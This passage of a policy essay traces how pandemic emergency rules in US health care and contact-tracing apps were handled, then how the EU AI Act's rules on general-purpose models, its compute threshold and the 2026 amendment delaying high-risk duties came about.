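| December 2022 | 31 December 2024 |
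| December 2024 | 31 March 2025 |
| March 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
| November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| February 2026 | 31 December 2027 |

The waivers lapsed twice when Congress failed to fund the government on time, for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and for a few days early in 2026. Congress restored them retroactively both times, but until it did, doctors could not be sure that Medicare would pay them. *Congress Extends Telehealth Flexibilities Through 2027*, from the AADSM, an association of dentists who treat sleep disorders, explains that Congress had tied the extensions to its annual spending bills. The newest expiry date falls outside the usual funding deadlines, which makes another accidental lapse less likely, according to ASHA (2026), the professional body for speech therapists and audiologists.

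Some pandemic measures have lasted longer. In December 2020, Congress made home video visits for mental health care permanent in Medicare, but it also required occasional in-person visits, a requirement it has repeatedly postponed. A programme that pays hospitals to treat seriously ill patients at home now runs until 30 September 2030, according to Baker Donelson's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended for Several More Years* (2026). The CONNECT for Health Act would make the remaining waivers permanent, but Congress has not passed it. A short extension looks cheaper in official budget estimates than a permanent change, and Congress can include it in a spending bill that it has to pass anyway.

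Health privacy was handled differently. The US rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) normally require a doctor to have a contract with any company that handles patients' information. On 17 March 2020 the office that enforces the rules announced, without changing their text, that it would not punish doctors who used ordinary video services such as FaceTime or Zoom in good faith. This leniency did not cover services open to the public, such as TikTok. The office ended it with the emergency in May 2023, gave doctors 90 days to adjust, and returned to normal enforcement that August. Because the leniency ended with the emergency and Congress did not intervene, there were no arguments every few months about renewing it.

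A 2004 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise an unapproved medical product in an emergency if it may work and its likely benefits outweigh its risks. Early in the pandemic, this power slowed testing. Hospital laboratories normally develop tests for their own use with little interference from the FDA, but after the health secretary declared an emergency for COVID tests on 4 February 2020, the FDA expected laboratories to get authorisation before using theirs. The government's own test was faulty, and the country had few others until 29 February, when the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before their paperwork was complete.

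The FDA then loosened the rules too far for antibody tests, which show whether a person has had the disease. From 16 March, companies could sell the tests after doing their own checks and notifying the agency. Many of the tests proved unreliable. On 4 May, seven weeks after loosening the rules, the FDA gave manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorisation, a change that required no legislation.

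In April 2020 the FDA also let companies offer some low-risk apps for psychiatric conditions without the usual review. That exemption ended in November 2023, six months after the public health emergency ended. The end of the emergency did not cancel emergency authorisations, which last until the health secretary ends the separate declaration they are based on or the FDA revokes them. Under the FDA's 2023 plan, makers of authorised devices should have 180 days' notice before that declaration ends.

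### Contact-tracing apps and the choice made by Apple and Google

Contact-tracing apps used Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to record which phones had been close to one another. Each phone broadcast a code that changed every few minutes, and it stored the codes it received from other phones. Designers disagreed about what should happen when a user tested positive.

In a centralised design, an infected person's phone sends the codes it has collected to a server run by the health authority. The server works out whose phones they came from and which owners were close enough for long enough to be at risk, and alerts them. In a decentralised design, the infected person's phone uploads only the keys that generated its own codes. Every other phone regularly downloads these keys, compares them with the codes in its memory and alerts its owner if there is a match, so no server receives a record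 of who met whom.

A central server lets epidemiologists see how the disease spreads and adjust the threshold for a warning. It also holds a record of people's contacts that a government could use for other purposes. Singapore first told users that it would use the data from its centralised app only for contact tracing, then disclosed in January 2021 that police could obtain it for criminal investigations. A decentralised design avoids that risk, but a technically skilled neighbour who logs the codes from phones passing the front door might work out which passer-by later tested positive.

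European authorities issued guidance quickly, without new legislation. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on COVID-19 Related Data Usage* (2020), the Commission issued a recommendation on 8 April, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, sent a letter on 14 April. The Commission then issued further guidance, and the EDPB published its full guidelines on 21 April. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools* (2020) said that apps should be voluntary and should not track people's location. The guidelines accepted both centralised and decentralised designs, but added that "in general, the decentralised solution is more in line with the minimisation principle", the rule that an organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs. Agence Europe's *EDPB publishes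 guidelines for mobile tracing applications* reported that this remark appeared at the bottom of the page.

Privacy authorities could also enforce existing law. Norway's app sent location and Bluetooth data to a central store. In June 2020 the country's data-protection authority told the health institute to stop, and that winter the institute replaced the app with a decentralised one.

On 10 April 2020 Apple and Google announced a shared system for contact tracing, which they released on 20 May. It was decentralised and open only to public health authorities, and apps that used it could not collect location data. Governments could build their own systems, but iPhones restricted how ordinary apps could use Bluetooth while the phone was locked or the user was doing something else. Only apps built on the Apple and Google system were exempt from this restriction.

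Britain first tried to build a contact-tracing app without Apple and Google's system. Its health service tested a centralised app on the Isle of Wight in May 2020 and found that it detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. The Apple and Google system detected 99% of both but was worse at judging distance. The government abandoned its design on 18 June and launched a decentralised app in September. Oxford researchers and colleagues later estimated that the new app had prevented between 280,000 and 590,000 infections by the end of the year.

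Germany switched earlier, on 26 April, and the reason is less clear. Apple would not relax its Bluetooth limits, and days earlier about 300 scientists had signed a letter warning against centralised systems. A Swiss-led group had published a decentralised design called DP-3T a week before Apple and Google's announcement, and the companies' system closely resembled it. France kept its centralised design after Apple refused a request to relax the limits. In the first three weeks people downloaded the French app 1.9 million times, and it sent 14 warnings.

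Centralised contact-tracing apps remained legal, but Apple and Google made them work badly on iPhones, so most European governments decided against them. The companies kept their control after the apps launched. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the British app that would have let infected users share a list of the places where they had checked in, because it broke their terms. Privacy authorities had also guided governments towards a decentralised design, but a regulator's order can be challenged in court. A government that disliked the companies' terms could only try to persuade them or build an app that worked less well. The EU's COVID certificate, by contrast, was governed by its own law, which had an expiry date.

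### The AI White Paper and the 2021 proposal

The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a discussion document, on 19 February 2020, days before Italy's first lockdowns. It asked for comments by 19 May, then extended the deadline to 31 May and later to 14 June, 26 days after the original date, as Agence Europe's *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14* (2020) reported. The consultation received 1,215 contributions.

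The timetable for the AI law slipped too. In January the Commission had planned to propose it in the last quarter of 2020. Officials commented in the Commission's *Annex I* (2020), a draft list of changes to its plans, that the law "could be possibly postponed to Q1 2021, but preferably not later". The Commission's *Adjusted Commission Work Programme 2020* (2020) made that change official on 27 May. The Commission gave general reasons for such delays, such as the need to draw lessons from the crisis and leave time for consultation. It could still keep a large technology proposal on schedule when it gave the work priority, as it did with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, planned for the end of 2020. The Dutch government objected to postponing the AI work, according to Agence Europe's *Post-pandemic recovery must give a strong focus to digital sector* (2020).

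The Commission published the proposal on 21 April 2021, three weeks after the revised deadline and four to seven months later than originally planned. The pandemic caused only part of this delay. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel inside the Commission that checks the analysis behind major proposals, met to discuss the AI law on 16 December 2020 and then rejected the analysis. It approved a revised version on 21 March 2021. The pandemic may have pushed back the first meeting, but the Board's rejection was a separate cause of delay.

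The text changed much more than the timetable did. The White Paper suggested that an AI application would normally count as high-risk if it both belonged to a risky sector, such as healthcare, and posed significant risks in its particular use. Recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, would always count. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* replaced these two tests with a list of specific high-risk uses, and also counted AI that serves as a safety component in products already subject to outside checks. It added bans too, for example on social scoring by public authorities.

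Nothing links these changes to the pandemic. The Commission had consulted widely, and Parliament had passed resolutions in October 2020 calling for rules on AI ethics. Many companies had asked for a narrower definition of AI and for rules that did not duplicate existing law.

The proposal also relied less on outside certifiers than the White Paper had suggested. The White Paper proposed an "objective, prior conformity assessment", which notified bodies might carry out. The 2021 draft let most makers of listed high-risk systems assess themselves and required outside checks chiefly for remote biometric identification. The Commission could later extend outside checks to the other listed systems, but it would have to consider whether notified bodies had enough capacity. Medical device makers were struggling with a shortage of that capacity at the time, but the Commission gave a different reason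 for its choice, which was that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with other kinds of AI.

The most likely trace of the pandemic is a new emergency exemption in the 2021 draft. The White Paper's discussion of conformity assessment had no such exemption. Article 47 let a national authority temporarily allow a high-risk system onto its market before the assessment was finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authority first had to conclude that the system met the law's substantive requirements, and it had to inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objected within 15 days, the permission stood. For medical devices, the proposal referred to Article 59 of the MDR, which lawmakers had rushed into force in April 2020.

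The timing makes a connection to the pandemic plausible, as does the preamble's explanation that quick access to new technology may be "crucial for health and safety". But the preamble to the clause does not mention the pandemic, and the Commission could well have written the clause without one. European directives on medical devices had contained similar exemptions since the early 1990s, and the Commission modelled much of the AI proposal on product-safety law. The final AI Act keeps the exemption as Article 46, reproduced in ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Article 46*, and goes further for police and civil protection authorities. In urgent cases they may use a system first and request permission during or after its use, but they must stop at once and discard the results if permission is refused.

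The delay probably made no difference to the content of the AI Act. If the Commission had published its proposal at the end of 2020, Parliament and the Council would have had less than four extra months before ChatGPT appeared, and neither was close to a final text when it did.

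## ChatGPT and the drafts of the EU AI Act

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act and six days before the Council settled its position. Parliament was still working on its own version. Over the following year, negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The Commission's proposal had no such chapter, but governments had been drafting clauses on general-purpose systems for a year before ChatGPT appeared.

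### A model with no single purpose

The Commission based its April 2021 proposal on intended purpose, the use for which a company designs and sells an AI system. The proposal banned a few uses, put strict duties on a list of high-risk ones, required systems such as chatbots to disclose that they were AI, and left most others alone. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the final negotiations.

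The 2021 proposal listed recruitment as a high-risk use of AI. Suppose a developer trains a large language model, which generates text, and sells access to it as a chatbot. A small software firm, the toolmaker, builds the model into a product that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the product. Under the proposal, the toolmaker was the "provider" of a high-risk system, the company responsible for it. It had to manage the product's risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs, make human oversight possible and show that the product was accurate and secure. The employer had to follow the instructions and watch for problems.

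The developer had sold a chatbot rather than a recruitment tool, so it had no binding duties for the tool. The Commission wrote in the preamble only that suppliers of pre-trained models "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that used them.

This arrangement suited models trained for one task. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) gives the example of a system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its developer knows what the system is for and can test it for that use. A chatbot model's developer may not know whether customers will use it to write poems, answer medical questions or screen job applications.

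Each way of classifying such a model had a drawback. If lawmakers classified it by its riskiest possible use, nearly every capable model would be high-risk, even if people used it mainly to write poems. If they relied on the developer's description, a model sold as a general assistant would escape the strict duties. If they regulated only finished products, those duties would fall on the companies building the products, which usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. Some dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone write malicious software, also have little to do with the listed uses. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared the lawmakers' task to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

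### The Council's drafts, 2021 and 2022

EU governments take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months, and the presidency chairs meetings and drafts compromise texts. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (29 November 2021), the Slovenian presidency added an article on general-purpose AI systems. It explained that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling one would not by itself bring any duties. Anyone who sold or used the system under their own name for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, became the provider. A company that built a regulated tool on another developer's system would therefore have all the duties, even though it could not easily carry out some of them. The article did make clear who was responsible.

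Less than six months later, the French presidency proposed the opposite. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 13 May, would have required a general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as part of one, to meet the high-risk requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, instructions, accuracy and security. The presidency left out logging and human oversight, which depend more on the finished product. For these systems, it also redefined the law's central concept, "intended purpose", as "possible use". The developer in the example would have to assess its chatbot with recruitment in mind, check its own compliance, keep the documents for ten years and give the toolmaker the information it needed.

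The French text had two large exceptions. The requirements did not apply to a developer that had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in its instructions, so a developer might avoid them by adding a paragraph to the manual. The developer had to exclude these uses in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The presidency also exempted small and medium-sized firms, broadly those with fewer than 250 staff, regardless of how many people used their models.

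The Czech presidency, which took over in July 2022, kept the idea of giving developers some high-risk duties. Governments disagreed about the details, so they left the Commission to settle them later through implementing acts. Ministers agreed the Council's position on 6 December, less than a week after ChatGPT's release. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that earlier Czech drafts already contained this part of the text, so the release can hardly have influenced it. Developers could still avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses. The developer in the example would therefore have none of these duties until the Commission had acted, and possibly none afterwards.

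### Parliament's foundation-model duties

Parliament had discussed general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, but its leading negotiators at first planned to do little about it. In February 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members in charge of the law, told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. In March he and his colleague Brando Benifei suggested treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would include many activities that were not risky at all, and Parliament looked for another approach.

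In *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, Coulter and Mukherjee (2023) reconstructed what happened next from interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. On 17 April, Tudorache and Benifei proposed requiring companies with generative AI to disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. The group agreed on a new draft within 11 days. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, six and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

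The new Article 28b covered "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers had coined for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It required developers to look for and reduce foreseeable harm from their models to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They also had to involve independent experts and document the risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models had to disclose that content was AI-generated, design the models not to produce illegal material, and publish a summary of the copyrighted works in the training data.

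The developer in the example had these duties even if nobody used its model for recruitment, and it could not avoid them by ruling out that use in the manual. The toolmaker kept all its high-risk duties. The French draft had extended duties to developers because of what customers might do with a model, but Parliament's text applied to the model whatever its use, which no Council draft had done.

### Resistance from France, Germany and Italy

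The trilogue on the whole law ran through the second half of 2023. By October negotiators were discussing a tiered scheme with heavier duties for the most capable models. The IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals, reported that on 10 November several large countries, including France and Germany, asked to withdraw the scheme, and Parliament's representatives walked out.

Eight days later, the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated a two-page paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks of AI "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology", and that lawmakers should not impose untested rules on foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to provide a model card, a document describing such things as the model's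 size, intended use and limits and the results of tests for bias and security. Companies would face no penalties at first. Sanctions could follow only after an observation period, if companies had repeatedly failed to correct breaches, and after a further study of how best to respond. In the example, the developer would have to give the toolmaker a model card and little else.

France had proposed duties for developers when it chaired the Council, and 18 months later it was leading the opposition to them. A presidency is supposed to find a compromise, so the 2022 draft was not necessarily the French government's own preference. But by 2023 France also had a promising developer in Mistral AI, while Germany had Aleph Alpha. Mistral started in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. It had 18 employees, so it would probably have qualified for the small-firm exemption that the French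 presidency had proposed in 2022.

The Commission offered a milder text that kept the tiers, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). On 28 November AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against dropping foundation models from the law, Verfassungsblog (2023) reported. The Spanish presidency circulated the compromise the same day in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", set light duties for all such models and added more for those with systemic risk. Companies could use approved codes of practice to show that they complied, so France, Germany and Italy would get their codes, but as a way to meet legal duties rather than replace them.

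Negotiators were also running out of time. Parliament faced elections in June 2024, and without a deal the law would probably have been delayed by at least another year. They began the final round on 6 December and worked for 22 hours before taking a break. By then they had provisionally agreed on the rules for models, but they argued for another day and a half, mainly about police use of AI such as facial recognition. They reached a deal late on 8 December, 373 days after ChatGPT's release.

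### What companies asked for

Many companies wanted the law to regulate uses of AI but not the models themselves. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that OpenAI made this argument to the EU just before it released ChatGPT and that Microsoft repeated it to the Commission in March 2023. The group counted 277 meetings about AI that members of Parliament recorded between January and mid-October 2023. Companies and trade associations took part in 185 of them, and civil society groups in about one in ten. March, the month of the abandoned high-risk proposal, had the most meetings, with 67. Senior Commission officials recorded 97 meetings that year, 84 with industry.

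During the trilogue, Microsoft asked governments to delete the references to independent experts. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Both companies opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. Fifteen trade associations led by CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, asked for the rules to cover only high-risk applications. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, and later took this back.

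The companies got some of what they wanted. Parliament dropped the high-risk label for chatbots, the final law does not require independent experts to check models, and most developers avoided the heaviest duties. But the law does regulate the models themselves, and it kept the copyright rules that Google, Microsoft and Meta had all opposed. Corporate Europe Observatory published its account while the talks were deadlocked and it feared that negotiators might severely weaken the model rules or scrap them. Its meeting counts show who had access to officials, but not who changed the text. There was also lobbying on the other side. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, campaigned for duties on developers from 2021 onwards.

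### The final rules

Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed in May. The law defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, regardless of how its developer releases it. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, note that the final text no longer has separate categories for foundation models and generative AI.

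Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Developers that release a model under an open licence need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model poses systemic risk.

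Systemic risk means a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models, for example to public health or security. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents to the authorities and protect the models against cyberattack. The law presumes that a model is capable enough for these duties to apply if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations, to train it. A developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many businesses use them.

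In the recruitment example, the developer now has the general duties, plus the extra ones if its model exceeds the threshold. The toolmaker still has the high-risk duties, though a 2026 amendment postponed them. If the toolmaker trains the model further on old job applications, it will rarely take on the developer's duties as well. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission's AI Office presumes that a company has become the provider of a systemic-risk model if its modifications use more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. The office knew of no modification that large.

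The duties for developers began on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply.

### Where the 10^25 threshold came from

Training compute is roughly the combined speed of the chips multiplied by the time they run. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 10^18 a second and need 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP. A regulator can estimate training compute before anyone has tested the model, which is the main attraction of a compute threshold.

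*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the idea to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. In July 2023 a group of researchers gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a level at which a model might have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). The order required developers to report to the government, and its main threshold was also 10^26. The Spanish presidency used the same figure in its draft of 28 November. Negotiators considered figures from 10^21 upwards and less than two weeks later settled on 10^25, a tenth of the Spanish figure.

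The choice determined whether the extra duties would apply to any model then on the market. Hacker (2023), a law professor commenting the day after the deal, thought even 10^25 was too high and recommended 10^24.

| Threshold in FLOP | Time on the cluster described above | Who proposed or adopted it | Models above it in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | about 3 years | July 2023 researchers, US order, Spanish presidency | none, by outside estimates |
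| 10^25 | about 116 days | final AI Act | GPT-4, perhaps Gemini and one or two others |
| 10^24 | about 12 days | Hacker | also GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard |

The number has a weak scientific basis. The July 2023 researchers offered theirs as a simple illustration, and it is unclear whether their "dangerous capabilities" are the same as the law's systemic risks. Developers can also make a small model perform better by training it on more and better data, so compute becomes a poorer guide to ability over time.

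The threshold also fits awkwardly with the law's own definition of high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the technology improves, while the threshold stays at 10^25 until someone changes it. Passing the threshold triggers a company's duties, but the law has no comparable trigger for revising the number. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to use its power to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

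### Did ChatGPT break the law's design?

The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel argues that ChatGPT exposed a flaw in the 2021 proposal that even a broad interpretation could not have fixed. The proposal classified AI systems by purpose, so it had no category for general-purpose models. Lawmakers therefore had to replace the law's structure, which in his view they could do only because they had not yet adopted the law. He concludes that broad wording cannot make a law future-proof when the assumptions behind it fail.

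Risto Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, disagrees about the role of the shock. He argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) that his institute and others pointed out the gap in August 2021, and that ChatGPT only made it "politically impossible to ignore". He helped to shape these provisions and has an interest in showing that the process worked, but the claim is easy to check.

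Documents from before November 2022 identify the problem and propose ways to deal with it, as we would expect if Uuk is right. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), most of them Cambridge researchers, named OpenAI's GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, dated 10 August. They described a firm adapting a general language model for legal or healthcare decisions, and asked whether that firm or the original developer should meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to settle the question "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market". The Future of Life Institute had published its own position paper six days earlier. The later Slovenian and French drafts gave opposite answers to the researchers' question.

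The drafts fit Schrepel's account, which implies that early repairs would still regulate systems by their purpose and that the structure would change only after ChatGPT. The Commission's 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" once. The Slovenian presidency then exempted general-purpose systems because they had no purpose, so it is a stretch to call its draft, as Uuk does, an early hint that they might need rules of their own. The French and Czech drafts put duties on developers only because of possible high-risk uses. In April 2023, Parliament took the decisive step of regulating the model whatever its use, two months after Tudorache had said that the law would not deal with the subject in depth.

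The negotiators kept the old categories, however, and added the new chapter for models alongside them. Recruitment remained a high-risk use, with much the same duties for the toolmaker. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* finds no substantial departure from the original risk-based approach. Critics had identified the problem in 2021, but it took ChatGPT to win the votes for addressing it. The final rules combined parts of several drafts with a numerical threshold that few people in Brussels had discussed before mid-2023.

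Schrepel's point about timing is stronger. If the EU had adopted the Commission's text in the summer of 2022, the Commission could have added new high-risk uses only within the eight areas already listed, as Clarke and colleagues had complained, and it could not have created duties for models. That would have required a new law. The EU postponed the medical device rules in three weeks in 2020, but that law mostly changed dates, and the AI Act took more than two and a half years to get from proposal to deal. Parliament could write ChatGPT's lessons into its position because it happened to be slower than the Council, which had already settled its own.

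### China's rules, narrowed after consultation

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI 132 days after ChatGPT's release, about two weeks before Parliament's negotiators agreed on their text. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data and their systems' output were truthful, which no developer of a language model could do. It also applied to research and to systems that the public would never use.

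Experts called China's draft rules on generative AI unworkable but expected them to survive largely intact, according to Brussee (2026) in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*. None of the ten contributors to one expert forum explicitly suggested that the authorities might overhaul the draft, but the authorities did so within 64 days of the end of the consultation. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the final rules dropped the guarantee of truthfulness, added articles on promoting the industry and covered only services open to the public in mainland China. Brussee attributes the change mainly to a conflict within the government between security and economic development, which the consultation brought into the open. The censorship requirements stayed, and companies remain liable for what their systems produce.

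In China, the developer in the recruitment example must assess the security of its public chatbot and retrain or otherwise modify the model if it produces illegal content. These rules do not apply to a recruitment tool that only the employer's own staff can use. European lawmakers treated that tool as high-risk in every draft of the AI Act, but spent two years deciding how to treat the chatbot.

China also avoided the problem of classification. It had issued rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021 and for deepfakes in 2022, and it wrote another set for generative AI, so officials did not have to fit the new technology into an older scheme. Chinese regulators can issue such rules without a legislative vote, which helps explain why the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, four months before the EU's trilogue ended.

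## The 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act

The EU amended the AI Act before most of it applied. Under the 2024 text, the duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools that rank job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date and postponed those duties by 16 months. It also reduced some other duties and banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

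### Eight months from proposal to publication

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament did the same on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45. A first attempt to reach a deal failed in April, according to the SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but negotiators succeeded early on 7 May. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July.

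| Rule | Date in the 2024 Act | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
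| At least one regulatory sandbox in or shared by each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

The marking rule requires developers of AI generators to tag the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The date was a compromise between the Commission and the Council, which wanted February 2027, and Parliament, which wanted November 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Systems launched since 2 August 2026 got no extra time to comply.

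Companies could not rely on the amendment until it became law. During the negotiations, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, advised businesses to keep planning for August 2026. Companies that followed this advice spent months preparing for a deadline that the amendment removed nine days before it was due.

For some products, the delay is permanent. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the maker later changes the design significantly. The amendment clarifies that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, as long as the maker lawfully sold at least one before the deadline. If the toolmaker sells its first copy of the recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that version indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the old date, only versions sold before August 2026 would have been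 exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, as the 2024 Act already required.

### Late standards, unready authorities and politics

In the preamble, lawmakers attribute the delay mainly to late standards and unprepared national authorities. The Act states many duties for high-risk systems in general terms. For example, the toolmaker must use sufficiently representative training data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act does not explain how to measure either. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to fill in those technical details. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, it has to interpret the duties itself, and the regulator may disagree.

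Governments also had to name the authorities that would supervise the rules and approve the notified bodies that would check some systems, and many were late. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) listed missing authorities, notified bodies, standards and guidance among the problems that could stop the rules from working on time. Under the amendment, notified bodies already authorised under product laws, such as the medical device rules, may assess AI in those products if they meet certain conditions. They have until January 2028 to apply for authorisation under the AI Act.

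These problems, including the late standards, explain the new dates but not the rest of the amendment. Lawmakers extended several privileges of small companies, such as simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, to firms with up to about 750 staff. They took machinery out of most of the AI Act and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law. They also weakened a duty to make sure that staff understand AI, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level.

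The amendment is part of a wider campaign to cut regulation. The Council's announcement, published as the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, links it to two 2024 reports, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, on Europe's single market and competitiveness. In November 2024, EU leaders meeting in Budapest called for a "simplification revolution", and from February 2025 the Commission proposed ten packages of cuts, covering subjects from farming to chemicals.

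Pressure from outside the EU institutions grew at the same time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The next day a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. It had similarly reversed its position on the medical device rules. The US government also attacked European digital rules during 2025, and President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose rules hurt American technology firms.

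It is hard to tell how much this pressure mattered. It probably made a delay easier to propose, but the amendment did not give large American developers what they most wanted, because it left the duties for general-purpose models and the timetable for enforcing them unchanged. Euronews (2025) reported that the trade association CCIA welcomed the delay but complained that the Commission had not raised the compute threshold for models with systemic risk. The late standards best explain the postponement, and the competitiveness campaign best explains most of the other relief.

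### What lawmakers could have foreseen in 2024

The delay in the standards was foreseeable. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. Negotiators did not agree on the law the standards were supposed to explain until seven months after that request. European standards often take about three years to write. At that pace, these would have been ready around May 2026, leaving companies three months to apply them.

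Lawmakers had prepared for missing standards. The 2024 Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" instead, and a company that follows these is also presumed to comply. But this fallback depended on the Commission writing the specifications in time, and when it proposed the delay, it listed them among the things that were late.

Experience with the medical device rules had also shown what happens when a law takes effect before its certifiers are ready. National authorities were a predictable weak point too, since governments had only a year after the Act entered into force to appoint them. The political change was harder to foresee. Draghi's report came out in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, and American voters elected Trump that November.

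### The trigger that lawmakers rejected

The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start after it had formally decided that companies had enough support, such as standards, common specifications or guidelines, to comply. The duties for listed uses would begin six months after that decision, and those for products 12 months after it. If the Commission made no decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

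If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that enough support was available, the recruitment toolmaker's duties would have started on 1 July 2027, five months before the date now in the law. A medical device maker's duties would have started on 1 January 2028, seven months before their current date. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the toolmaker's start date, because the latest possible date would have come first.

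This was close to the kind of trigger that Kolt and colleagues had found missing from the AI Act. But a trigger needs a measurable condition, and this one depended on the Commission's opinion. The law firm Kennedys notes in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that publishing standards would not have been enough to trigger the duties, because the Commission also had to decide that the support was adequate. The Commission could also have relied on guidelines without waiting for standards. A company following the standards bodies' progress would therefore still not have known when its duties would begin.

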